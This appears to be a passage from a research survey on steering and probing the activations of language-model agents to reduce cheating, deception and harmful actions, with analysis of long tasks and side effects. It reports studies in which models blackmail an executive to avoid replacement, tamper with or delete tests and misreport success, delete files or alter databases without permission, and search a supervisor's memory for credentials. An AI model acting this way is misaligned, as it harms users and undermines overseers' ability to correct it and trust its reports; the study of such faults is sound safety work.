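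A probe can in principle act earlier than a check on the finished response. In one example from the paper, the probe's estimate of the probability that a code reviewer would overstep began to rise before the reviewer wrote any replacement code, but the results do not show how much warning the probes usually gave. The best layer for detection was generally close to the best layer for steering, in the middle to later part of the network. In the deepest layers, the probes still worked well but steering had little effect.

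The method needs recorded examples of overstepping for every role, and GPT-4o judged which runs counted as overstepping. An operator of the coding agent would also have to collect and label enough examples of tampering to train a probe. The edit might not trigger on new ways of cheating that don't resemble those examples.

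## Editing language-model agents that cheat, deceive or blackmail

Cheating, lying and blackmail are more serious faults than a code reviewer stepping outside its role, and it is harder to tell whether an edit has corrected them. If an edit makes the coding agent tamper with fewer tests, the agent may be less inclined to cheat, but it may also be cheating in ways that are harder to see, or finishing less work of any kind. To tell these apart, an engineer has to count honest solutions as well as cheating, check the changed files rather than trust the agent's account of them, and repeat the experiment with random vectors of the same length.

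### Desperation, calm and blackmail

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes edits to its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers listed 171 words for emotions and had the model write short stories in which characters experience each one. They then recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories and extracted a vector for each emotion. In other documents, each vector was most active in passages that clearly involved its emotion. The vectors also responded to meaning. When the researchers changed only the number in a prompt so that a user reported taking a larger dose of Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. Anthropic does not treat these results as evidence that the model has feelings.

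In the blackmail test, the model plays an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed someone 22% of the time across a set of these scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails anyone, so Anthropic had largely fixed this fault before release without a run-time edit.

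Other emotions had less orderly effects. Adding a moderate amount of "anger" increased blackmail, but adding a large amount made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A test that counted only blackmail would record the stronger edit as an improvement. Reducing "nervous" also increased blackmail, perhaps because it made the model less hesitant.

*Gemotions* repeated the blackmail test on Gemma4-31B, using vectors built from 171,000 generated stories. The unedited model blackmailed in 86% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 89%, subtracting "calm" raised it to 91%, and adding "calm" lowered it to 82%. These changes all go in the expected direction, but distinguishing a four-point drop from chance would take several hundred runs per condition. Even if the drop is real, it is a small improvement, because the edited model still blackmails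 in most runs.

The "calm" vector may reduce blackmail by making the model less likely to take any drastic step. Researchers could check this with a version of the scenario in which the emails reveal an emergency that the assistant should report. If the edited model still raises the alarm, the edit has probably affected something closer to the cause of the blackmail, but if it carries on sorting emails, the edit has made it passive.

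These vectors would also be difficult to use as triggers for an edit, because they mostly track the emotion relevant to the current passage, not a lasting mood. The "desperate" reading rose when the model read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, and again when the model, as Alex, considered its own options and chose blackmail. A detector that switched on "calm" whenever the reading was high would therefore also react to other people's desperation. The reading returned to normal once the model went back to routine emails, so there is no obvious long-lived variable that an operator could correct just once.

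### Cheating on impossible coding tasks

Anthropic also tested the emotion vectors on coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model's function had to sum a list of numbers impossibly fast. Its first solution was correct but too slow. The model then noticed that all the test lists shared a mathematical property and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but did not work for lists in general. The "desperate" reading rose after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed.

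Across a set of similar tasks, adding the "desperate" vector increased cheating and adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Subtracting "calm" made the model cheat more and write outbursts in capital letters. Adding "desperate" increased cheating by about as much, but the model's written reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. An operator who judged an edit by how frantic the agent sounded could therefore be badly misled. Anthropic counted the cheating itself, so its result for "calm" is more than a change of tone. However, a calmer model might also give up sooner, so a full test would include difficult tasks that do have an honest solution.

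*Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a thesis from the University of California San Diego, targets cheating more directly. It derives a "cheating direction" from contrasting examples and subtracts it from a coding model's residual stream while the model works on 103 ImpossibleBench tasks. One version of the edit applies only while the model reads the prompt, and the other also applies while it writes its answer.

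| Edit | Cheated | Solved legitimately |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 23.3% |
| While reading the prompt | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| While reading and writing | 1.0% | 13.5% |

No legitimate solution can pass the altered tests in ImpossibleBench, so the last column presumably counts solutions that satisfied the written specification. Cheating fell from 8 tasks to about 4 or 1, depending on the edit, and legitimate solutions fell from 24 to about 13 or 14. Both edits therefore prevented more legitimate solutions than cheats.

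Comparing the drop in cheats with the drop in legitimate solutions helps show whether the edits simply made the model less able. The prompt-only edit left 54% of the legitimate solutions. The same proportional loss would have left about four of the eight cheats, which is what happened, so this result gives no reason to think the edit affected cheating in particular. The longer edit left 58% of the legitimate solutions but only one cheat, where a general loss of ability would have left four or five. If each cheat had independently had a 58% chance of surviving, one or none would remain only about 1% of the time. The longer edit probably acted on cheating itself, although it also did a lot of other damage.

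On the tasks where the model was most prone to cheat, the prompt-only edit seemed better at preventing it. With that edit, the model never cheated and solved 31.3% of the tasks legitimately, while with the longer edit it cheated on 6.3% and solved 50% legitimately. These percentages would fit a subset of 16 tasks, in which case the model cheated on only one task with the longer edit.

The thesis suggests that the model becomes committed to cheating mainly while it reads the prompt. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* supports this, since editing activations on the prompt gave less cheating and better accuracy than editing them on the response. But an agent keeps reading new text as it works. The coding agent might commit to tampering only when it reads its fifth failed test run, so an edit limited to the user's original request could miss that point.

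### A good detector and a weak edit

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied test tampering using a direction that separated cheating from honest attempts very well. They trained two small models by reinforcement learning on programming problems and let them rewrite the function that tested their code. The models often could not solve the problems and eventually learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed.

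The researchers built a "shortcut" direction from 60 pairs of sentences about non-coding situations, such as closing support tickets without fixing anything. The direction ranked a cheating attempt above a non-cheating one 97% of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style did so only 51% to 57% of the time, close to chance.

They then compared several ways of discouraging the habit during training. One edited the model's activations to remove the positive part of the "shortcut" reading whenever the model generated an attempt. Another left the activations unchanged and reduced the reward for attempts with a high reading. A third used Claude 4.5 Haiku to judge whether an attempt was cheating and penalised it if so.

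| Method used in training | Phi-4-mini: cheated | Phi-4-mini: solved honestly | Llama-3.2-3B: cheated | Llama-3.2-3B: solved honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Internal edit | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Reward penalty from the reading | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers measured cheating when the model could edit the tests, and honest solutions when it could not. Honest solutions became more common as cheating fell, so lost ability cannot explain the drop in cheating. But the internal edit was much less effective than a reward penalty based on the same direction. Wu and Tang think this is because training could change the weights to get around the blocked direction. A deployed agent with fixed weights could not adapt like this, so the comparison may understate how well the edit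 would work after release.

They also point out that restricting write access to the tests is generally simpler than intervening on activations. The operator of the leap-year agent could make the test files read-only, which would stop the agent from changing 366 to 365. The agent could still add a special case to the source file to pass a particular test.

### Calm and destructive actions

Experiments on Claude Mythos Preview give a reason for caution about adding "calm" as a general correction for coding agents, although the results for Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, suggest that it might be a good one. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Mythos Preview describes sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the model took hard-to-reverse actions without permission. For example, it deleted files that the user had not asked it to delete, overwrote another developer's branch and changed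 a production database in response to a diagnostic question.

The researchers cut these sessions off just before the destructive action and had an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue them with various edits to its internal state. Adding vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more likely. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less likely, as did vectors for traits such as "cautious", "analytical" and "perfectionist". In unedited sessions, readings for positive emotions were also higher just before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought.

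The effect seems to depend on whether the model writes out its reasoning before acting. Positive emotions made it do so less often, while negative emotions and the careful traits made it do so more often. The model was generally less likely to do damage after writing out its reasoning, apparently because this drew attention to the risks. But in the blackmail scenario, its reasoning led to the harmful action. A relaxed state might therefore help with one fault and worsen the other. The two sets of experiments used different models and slightly different emotions, so "calm" may not have both effects in one agent. Still, an operator who added "calm" to stop test tampering would have good reason to check for deleted files.

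For the careful traits, the edit seems more to correct the behaviour than to disguise it, because the model considers the risk and then acts differently. The change might still come from a general reluctance to act. Sessions in which the user has clearly authorised a deletion would help test this, since a well-corrected agent should still carry it out. The size of the improvement is also unclear, because Anthropic reports the difference between adding a vector and subtracting it. If adding "cautious" prevented few destructive actions and subtracting it caused many, the difference would be large even though the correction was weak.

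### Two ways to stop a search for credentials

In another Claude Code session, a user asked Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model did not have the credentials to sign it and said so. When the user objected that it had signed changes before, it searched the file system for access tokens, then tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. While it did this, a sparse-autoencoder feature that Anthropic had labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active.

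Anthropic tried both raising and lowering this feature, and both reduced the search for credentials. When the researchers lowered it, the model did not consider searching the supervisor's memory and kept working on the bug by ordinary means. When they raised it, the model stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused to go on. Credential searches alone would not have distinguished these outcomes, but Anthropic also measured refusals.

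Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. A small increase can make the action more prominent, and a larger one can trigger refusal. In some other settings, moderate increases raised the rate of misconduct, while larger ones led mainly to refusals. An engineer who tested only one strength could therefore conclude that raising the feature is dangerous if the edit was weak, or safe if it was strong.

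Lowering the feature looks like the better choice for this session. But if the feature helps the model recognise dangerous code, the edited agent might miss a security flaw in its own work. Testing the edit on ordinary security reviews would show whether this happens.

In another case, Mythos Preview behaved much like the leap-year agent. A user told it to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted the file containing that test, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five tests passed and did not mention the deletion. A feature related to knowingly breaking rules was active as it deleted the file. That feature is a candidate for editing, but the credential experiment shows that its label is not enough to determine whether to strengthen or weaken it.

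Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes steering Mythos 5 against awareness of a grader, which affected how it communicated in coding environments. That change does not by itself show that the agent cheats less, just as Sonnet 4.5's composed tone did not mean it was solving its tasks honestly.

### Honesty in a game of deception

An operator could also target the lies that agents often tell after misconduct. Herbster and colleagues built an honesty direction for Llama-3.3-70B from 50 scenarios in which an assistant had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. They applied this direction with the two selective edits described earlier. One sets a dishonest reading to an honest value, and the other mirrors it across the probe's boundary.

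On 112 new scenarios, the model's honesty score averaged 24 out of 100 when its system prompt told it to deflect and 93 when the prompt told it to be truthful. With the deflecting prompt, the setting edit raised the score to 77 and the mirroring edit to 62. Both edits gave 42 when applied only to the response. As with cheating, editing the activations while the model read its prompt helped, although here the prompt itself contained the instruction to deceive.

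The researchers then used the same direction in Among Us, a game in which impostors must lie to the other players to win. They edited only the two impostors, whose win rate fell from 51% to 5% with the setting edit and to 20% with the mirroring edit.

Herbster and colleagues attribute this to honesty rather than worse play, because they say the edits cause no measurable loss of ability. But in their own results, the setting edit lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 82.2% to 65.8%. The mirroring edit lowered it only to 78.9% and still eliminated most of the impostors' wins, so honesty probably explains much of the effect. A good control would be to apply the same edits to the crewmates, who have little reason to lie. If they also started losing, the edits would be damaging their play. Counting false statements during the discussions would measure honesty more directly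 than the win rate does.

### Honest answers from a misaligned model

In Among Us, the agents lie because the game rewards it. The researchers also tested a model whose bad behavior came from fine-tuning on risky financial advice. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. The researchers took the honesty direction from the original model, applied it to the fine-tuned one, and measured honesty with MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

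| Model | Misaligned answers | Honesty on MASK |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 56.3% |
| Fine-tuned on risky advice | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Fine-tuned, setting edit | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| Fine-tuned, mirroring edit | 20.8% | 74.6% |

Both edits made the fine-tuned model more honest than the original, but at least half of the misaligned answers remained. This is not surprising, since a model can give harmful advice without contradicting anything it believes. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, which is useful for an operator who has a trusted earlier version of an agent, but it corrected dishonesty much better than the wider misalignment. The tests only covered answers to questions, so they don't show how the fine-tuned model would act with tools.

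AuditBench separates honesty from good behaviour even more clearly. Its models have a hidden behaviour and are trained not to confess to it, and an investigator agent tries to identify it. The investigator succeeded in 42% to 44% of cases without steering, and in 83% to 91% when it could apply the new honesty edits to the model under investigation. The original benchmark's honesty-steering tool had reached only 35% to 39%, so the choice of direction and edit matters a great deal.

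Success in these audits means that the model reveals its hidden behaviour, whether or not the behaviour stops. The same edit might make the leap-year agent admit that it changed the expected answer from 366 to 365, but not stop it from making the change. The admission would still help an operator who had seen only the agent's report of success, because the operator could then correct the fault in some other way.

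<!-- Note to the editor: S4, the primary paper on emotion concepts, is not used here. The request to confirm its use comes from the researcher's note supplied with the page, not from the paper itself: another address for the same paper was refused as "not to be used", and no confirmation has been given. The emotion study is told from S3, which gives the direction of the steering effects but no steered rates. -->

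## Whether an edit keeps working over a long task

Most of the tests of cheating and deception covered a single answer or a short scenario. The leap-year agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and an edit that works at the start could fail later in several ways. Its effect could fade, so that the agent goes back to tampering with tests. The effect could persist while small harms accumulate, such as repetitive text or slightly worse repairs. Or the effect could stay the same but become inappropriate, for example because the user changes the specification and asks the agent to update the tests. A success rate for the whole task doesn't distinguish between these failures.

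### How the effects of an edit accumulate

Suppose the software adds the same vector at one layer to every token the agent writes. Belitsky and colleagues explain that the effect spreads to later layers, and to later tokens through the altered keys and values in the cache. Each new token is therefore affected both by its own added vector and by the earlier altered tokens it attends to.

Suppose, for a rough estimate, that at each layer above the edit, attention adds to the new token 10% of the shift in the tokens it reads. If none of the earlier tokens carry the edit, the new token's shift keeps its original size. If all of them do, the shift grows by 10% per layer, and after ten layers it is $1.1^{10} \approx 2.6$ times as large. The edit's effective strength would then rise as edited text fills the context, even though $\alpha$ never changes.

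In this calculation, the growth stops once the whole context carries the edit, because the network has a limited number of layers. The effect can also build up through the text, where this limit doesn't apply. If the edit makes the model repeat a phrase, each repetition becomes part of its input and makes another more likely. An agent's actions also change what it observes next. If the edit leads the coding agent to break a function, later test results will show the failure, whatever is in the cache.

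Belitsky and colleagues' one-time cache edit avoids these repeated pushes. The stored keys and values do not pass through the network again, so an engineer can change them at every layer without one layer's edit adding to another's. But the edited entry belongs to a single token, whose share of attention can shrink as the transcript grows. If attention were spread evenly, that share would fall from 0.1% in a context of 1,000 tokens to 0.001% in one of 100,000. Real attention is far from even, so the decline may be much smaller, but Belitsky and colleagues tested the method on short reasoning questions and did not measure the decline.

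The software could also recompute the cache from the text at every turn. If the edit is off while the model processes the transcript, the new keys and values are computed without it, and its past use affects later turns only through the agent's earlier words and actions. If the edit is on, it is applied to the whole transcript, including tool outputs, so recomputing alone does not remove the accumulation.

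Rereading the text can help a model when errors build up in its cache. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026), two models took turns answering questions in 50 dialogues, and software translated the cache from one model to the other at each turn. With one pair of models, only 26% of replies at the fifth turn contained the right answer, compared with 70% when the model reread the text. Steering vectors differ from translation errors, but their effects also build up in the cache.

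Rereading the whole transcript at every turn takes a lot of compute, though. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, a 200-turn session contains 200,000 tokens, but rereading it every turn means processing about 20 million.

A simpler way to limit how much an edit's effects build up is to edit fewer tokens. Vitenko cites work in which editing every token made a model incoherent after a few turns. His edit against excessive checking applies only at paragraph breaks, which are about 3% to 5% of tokens. In a test on 120 questions, its effect did not fade. From the 31st to the 50th paragraph, 46.8% of paragraphs in unedited answers began with an expression of doubt, compared with 43.1% in answers edited with random vectors and none in answers with his edit. Repetition did not increase either. But the edit shortens answers, so the few edited answers that reached a 31st paragraph may not have been typical.

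Vitenko also measured the effect of the cache directly. He ran 789 finished answers through the model twice, once with the edits and once without, and compared the probability of every token. The edits could reach most tokens only through the cache, and for 99.1% of those tokens the probability changed by no more than 20%. The other 0.9% comes to about 22 tokens per answer. The effect of the cache was small. But because both runs used the same words, the comparison leaves out any effect that builds up when the edits change the words the model writes and those words influence what it writes next.

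### Twenty turns of conversation

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested edits to every token over much longer exchanges. Their method tries to remove everything from a steering vector except the target concept. It subtracts the average of many concepts' means from the target concept's mean, then keeps only the part of the result that lies along directions in which examples of the target stand out from examples of the other concepts.

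They compared this with a standard difference-of-means vector and with a system prompt telling the model to work the concept into its responses. For each method, Qwen3-8B held 30 conversations of 20 turns on five concepts, such as islands or negative art criticism. The first turn was an ordinary request, and the other 19 were generic follow-up questions that relied on the earlier conversation. The software kept the same cache throughout. A second language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept and for fluency. The table gives the share of replies that scored at least 1, averaged over the first three turns and the last three.

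| Method | Concept present | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% → 2% | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% |
| Standard steering vector | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

The standard vector's effect on the concept persisted almost perfectly, but damage accumulated until the model got stuck in repetitive loops. With the system prompt, the replies stayed fluent but the concept faded. The new method did much better than the standard vector even though it also edits every token, so irrelevant content in the standard vector probably caused much of the accumulated damage. Fluency still fell by 15 points with the new method, which is worrying for an agent that might run for 200 turns.

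Xenos and colleagues chose each edit's strength based on its first-turn results, and a weaker standard vector might have lasted longer. The model also always picked the most likely next token, which tends to encourage loops. After the first turn, the ratings no longer measured whether a reply was relevant to the request, so a model that talked about islands whatever the user asked could still get full marks. The new method's final nine-point lead over the system prompt is based on only 30 conversations per method. Most importantly for agents, the model had no tools, so a bad reply could not damage a file or lead to a misleading test result.

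### Edits that fade

An edit's effect can also fade as the context grows. *DIAL* (2026) trains a small adapter to steer a model. When the researchers put ten requests in one conversation, the adapter scored 0.65 lower on the second to tenth requests than when the model received each one separately. By the tenth turn its score was 0.75, compared with 0.16 for no steering. The researchers then put unrelated earlier turns before half the training requests, and the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout the conversation. An engineer building a vector for the coding agent should probably include examples from late in long sessions.

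More encouragingly, Herbster and colleagues found that the intended trait stayed more stable in steered models than in unsteered ones, in 5-turn conversations about honesty and 10-turn conversations about dismissiveness.

An operator usually can't apply an edit briefly and expect its effect to last. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases tested, the subtraction removed the effect unless it came late in the network, so the model had not quickly turned the vector into a representation of its own. That experiment tested persistence across the layers of a single computation, but the Sokoban researchers also had to repeat their plan edits at each step.

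An edit can stop working even while it is still being applied. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) tracked the activations of robot policies during edited runs. In successful runs, the activations stayed close to those of ordinary successes. In failed runs, they either shifted only part of the way toward that pattern or returned to the path typical of failure. It is unclear whether the activations went off course before the task began to fail or after, because once a robot has dropped an object, its camera shows a failing task and the activations should reflect that.

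### Small harms over many steps

Suppose an edit spoils 2% of the steps that the agent would otherwise have got right. If the errors are independent, the chance that a 50-step task has no spoiled step is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

Over 200 steps it is less than 2%. To keep 90% of 200-step tasks free of spoiled steps, the edit could spoil at most about one step in 1,900. A test on 100 single decisions would be far too small to confirm such a low rate.

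The independence assumption matters a great deal. Suppose the edit spoils 20% of steps in one task out of ten and none in the others. The average is still 2%, but about 90% of 50-step tasks have no spoiled steps, and the rest go very badly. Harm is also concentrated in fewer tasks if one error makes others more likely.

Agents can also recover from errors. If the coding agent notices and repairs three quarters of its spoiled steps, lasting errors fall to 0.5% of steps, and the chance of finishing 50 steps without one rises to 78%. How often agents actually recover has to be measured. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) labels 6,923 actions by coding agents by whether somebody should step in, and separates errors that are beginning to spread from imperfect actions that the agent is already correcting.

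Research on written corrections suggests that even one interruption can make an agent less likely to finish its task. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, took 1,864 recorded agent runs and inserted a corrective message at each step except the last, letting the agent finish each time. The four kinds of message included a critic's feedback and a stronger model's suggested action. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a message at a random step lowered the completion rate of runs that had originally succeeded. The average drop was up to 14 percentage points for one model and 32 for another. Some of this may be chance, because rerunning a successful task can only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. An internal edit might disturb the agent less than a message does, but it usually applies at many more steps.

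### Coding agents over hundreds of turns

Very few experiments have applied internal edits over tens or hundreds of tool calls. Luan, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback*, come closest, with coding tasks that take from 10 to more than 200 turns. They reproduced TACT, an earlier method that reads two directions related to overthinking and overacting and edits the activations when a reading $z$ leaves its normal range. One version, Cap, moves the reading to the edge of the range. The other, Gate, moves it by an adjustable amount:

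$$z' = z + \lambda\,(\text{clip}(z, -k, k) - z).$$

Here, clip returns the value between $-k$ and $k$ that is nearest to its input. With $k = 2$ and a reading of 3, $\lambda = 0.5$ gives 2.5 and $\lambda = 1$ gives 2.

Luan and colleagues point out that the right edit can change during a task. More investigation helps while the agent is diagnosing an unfamiliar failure, but only delays the repair once the agent has enough evidence. They built a system that chooses among eight settings of $k$ or $\lambda$ at every turn. It predicts how well each setting would keep the readings in range, and after each task it uses the final result to correct those predictions. They compared this system with a fixed setting and a simpler system that chooses one setting per task. The table gives the share of tasks solved by Qwen3.5-27B.

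| Edit | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| Cap, fixed | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| Cap, chosen per task | 62.0% | 31.5% |
| Cap, chosen per turn | 65.0% | 34.8% |
| Gate, fixed | 57.0% | 30.3% |
| Gate, chosen per task | 58.0% | 27.0% |
| Gate, chosen per turn | 63.0% | 32.6% |

Even the fixed edits improved the results, so any harm that accumulated did not outweigh their benefits. This is evidence that an edit can keep working over a long task, but the differences are small. On Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, choosing Cap's setting at every turn solved only two more than keeping it fixed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, but all seven rates are whole percentages, which is more likely if the test used only 100 of them. In that case, even the seven-point gain from fixed Cap could be due to chance.

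A smaller test in the same paper used Gate on four tasks at five strengths. The agent solved at most two tasks at any one strength, but would have solved three if the best strength for each task had been chosen in hindsight. But one task was solved at strengths of 0.25, 0.5 and 2 and not at 1 or 1.5, which is more likely due to ordinary variation between runs than to a real advantage of very weak or very strong edits.

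Luan and colleagues also prove that their system loses little compared with the best single setting, and that the loss shrinks as its predictions improve. The proof assumes that each turn adds a separate reward and that a choice at one turn doesn't affect the rewards available later. An agent that deletes a file at turn 20 breaks both assumptions. In the experiments, the researchers measured only whether the agent solved each task, so the results don't show whether the edit weakened over time or caused small harms along the way.

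### Choosing the right moment

Adjusting an edit's strength based on measured behaviour, as some of the robot controllers do, can help when the required strength changes. It is harder to tell when a different correction, or none, would be better. Li and colleagues tested how well 14 measures of an agent's uncertainty identify the steps where a correction would help. The measures that best identified failing runs tended not to be the best at locating these steps. Even the best measure's ranking of the steps in a failed run correlated only weakly with the actual benefit of correcting them, with a typical correlation of 0.15. A trigger that correctly detects a failing run may therefore still apply an edit at the wrong step.

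Li and colleagues did better by training a monitor on the measured results of correcting each step. The monitor raised scores by an average of 7.8 points over unmodified agents. An operator could collect similar data for an internal edit, but they needed about 82,000 continuations to collect theirs.

Engineers can also prepare different edits for different parts of a task. *REVEAL* (2026) builds its steering directions from events at matching stages of an interaction and applies a direction once before each response. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) uses separate vectors for planning a whole task and for carrying out single steps. A direction may carry over to new situations even if its strength has to be adjusted. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found that a direction for prompting tool calls still worked on new tasks and interfaces, although the researchers recalibrated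 its strength for new domains.

### Pressure to finish

Some faults appear mainly near the end of a task. In *Polished but Unresolved*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that submit travel plans that look finished but break some of the user's requirements. They call the internal state behind this fault "late-stage pressure". The coding agent might have a similar fault if it reported success without running the remaining tests.

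The researchers trained a probe on Qwen3-14B to recognise the state. They contrasted polished but faulty submissions with good submissions and with steps where the agent was still making progress. Without the good submissions, the probe might have learned only to detect that the agent was about to finish. The probe ranked a faulty submission above a good one 89% of the time.

At points where the agent was at risk of submitting too early, subtracting the difference between activations for faulty and good submissions during the first few tokens of an action raised the share of cases in which it kept working from 28% to 38%. Adding the difference instead left the share almost unchanged, at 27%. A written list of unmet requirements and suggested next steps raised it to 87%, but that list relied on annotations a deployed agent would not have.

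In the complete system, the probe's score before each action determines what happens next. Below 0.4, the agent continues as normal, and from 0.4 to 0.65 it receives an internal edit. Above 0.65, it has to write out which requirements remain and how to meet them. On 120 travel-planning tasks, the overall score rose from 19.0 to 19.9 with the edit alone, 21.4 with the written step alone and 22.6 with both. These scores use the best of three attempts at each task, and no plan met every requirement.

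Timing seemed to matter here too. Adding the written step once at a random point gave a score of 18.4, and adding it every three turns gave 20.8. The number of interventions also differed, so timing may not be the only reason for the gap.

Chen and colleagues did not report what the edit does when the agent is about to submit a good plan. An edit that discourages finishing could make the agent keep working unnecessarily or spoil the plan. The complete system did lengthen the average run, from 4.6 turns to 7.9 and from 7.6 tool calls to 9.0. These runs are still much shorter than many coding sessions, so "late" here means after about eight tool calls.

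## Side effects, and the difference between changing a decision and repairing it

An internal edit can keep working for a whole session and still make an agent worse, because it also acts on decisions that needed no correction. Its collateral damage is the set of decisions that were right before the edit and wrong after it. An edit can also replace one fault with another. If the leap-year agent stops changing the expected answer and deletes the test instead, the count of changed answers will fall even though the agent is still cheating.

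*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) measures both problems in language models that decide whether to use a tool. Its audit, SAKIKO, uses the When2Call benchmark, where a model can call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline. Each question comes with four written responses, one for each action, and the model's choice is the response it scores highest. No tool runs, so the audit tests the choice of action but not what happens afterwards.

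### Where the changed decisions go

Li and Li targeted one kind of error in Qwen3-8B, in which the model calls a tool when it should decline. A probe, which they call a router, reads the activations at layer 26. If it detects the error, the software runs the input again and adds a vector at layer 21. To build the vector, they calculated the direction in which changing the activations would most favour the right response over the wrong one for each training error, then averaged these directions.

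On the test questions, the model made this error 87 times. The router missed 15 of the errors, and another 20 stayed the same despite the edit. The other 52 decisions changed. In 38 of them the model now declined, as it should, and in 14 it moved to another wrong action. The target-hit rate is the share of changed decisions that reached the right action:

$$\frac{38}{38 + 14} = \frac{38}{52} \approx 73.1\%.$$

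This rate ignores the errors that the edit left unchanged. The net target gain includes them, and also subtracts the moves to another wrong action:

$$\frac{38 - 14}{87} = \frac{24}{87} \approx 27.6\%.$$

The 14 decisions were already wrong before the edit, so changing them did not lower accuracy. Subtracting them may be too harsh in some cases, since a needless question to the user usually does less harm than a needless tool call. The two measures also overlap, because the net target gain is positive exactly when the target-hit rate is above one half. The clearest figure for an operator may be the share of errors the edit repaired, which was 38 of 87, or 44%.

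Accuracy doesn't show how often a correction replaces one wrong action with another. Li and Li also tried shifting the scores of the four responses directly, without changing any activations. Over the whole test, this gained 39 correct decisions, and the internal edit gained 40. But the score shift changed 21 errors to a different wrong action, compared with 14 for the edit, though that difference could be due to chance.

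### Correct decisions that an edit spoils

Li and Li targeted three kinds of error at once in Phi-3.5-mini. The router triggered the edit on 200 wrong decisions and 93 correct ones. Of the wrong decisions, 107 became correct, 46 changed to another wrong action and 47 stayed the same. The edit also made 52 of the 93 correct decisions wrong. The model gained $107 - 52 = 55$ correct decisions, which raised its accuracy from about 48% to 58%.

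The same kind of change can be a repair or a mistake, depending on the request. Li and Li give the example of a model that was about to search for flights but, after an edit, asks the user for more information. If the user forgot to name the departure city, asking is right. If the user wants a flight's status and no tool can look it up, the model should decline, so asking is a new error. If the request was complete, the edit has replaced a correct tool call with an unnecessary question.

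The edit spoiled 52 of the 93 correct decisions it touched (55.9%), or 19.7% of all 264 correct decisions. The higher figure measures the risk to a correct decision once the edit is on. The lower figure measures the total loss on this test and includes 171 correct decisions that the router left alone. An operator who saw only the lower figure might not realise that the edit was more likely than not to spoil a correct decision it touched. Making the router more cautious did not help much, since the edit still spoiled over half of the correct decisions it touched when the router had to be 90% confident.

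The overall gain also depends on how often the agent is wrong before the edit. Phi-3.5-mini got 284 of the 548 test questions wrong. The edit corrected 37.7% of its errors and spoiled 19.7% of its correct decisions. If these rates held for an agent that errs in only 10% of decisions, then in every 1,000 decisions the edit would correct about 38 and spoil about 177. The edit would correct more decisions than it spoiled only if the agent was wrong more than about 34% of the time.

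This was the most damaging of five runs. The others gained 53 to 67 correct decisions overall, but every run spoiled at least 16 decisions that had been correct. Even 16 is 6.1% of the correct decisions, above the 5% limit that Li and Li set for their later tests.

### Random directions and unproven repairs

A gain in accuracy does not show that the edit's direction matters. Most of the decisions the router selects are wrong, so almost any edit that changes them has a fair chance of helping. Li and Li therefore repeated their tests with the same router but used random vectors of the same length as the original edit.

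With Phi-3.5-mini, the real vector gained 55 decisions and a random one gained 14. Applying the vector for one kind of error to a different kind lost 17. With Qwen2.5-7B, the real vector gained 79, while ten random vectors gained 25 on average and the best of them gained 50. Two models failed the test. With Mistral-7B, the real vector gained 12, fewer than the random vectors' average of 29. With Llama-3.1-8B, as many as 5 of 20 random vectors did at least as well as the real one.

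For three other models, Li and Li finalized the vectors, strengths and criteria before opening the test data. None of 59 random vectors matched the real vector's net target gain in any of these models. To claim a repair, they also required the 95% confidence interval for the target-hit rate to lie entirely above 50%.

| Model | Errors | Moved to right action | Moved to another wrong action | Target-hit rate | Correct decisions spoiled, of those touched | Repair claimed |
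|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87 | 38 | 14 | 73% | 0 of 6 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | 124 | 37 | 27 | 58% | 1 of 50 | No |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 17 | 10 | 63% | 1 of 11 | No |

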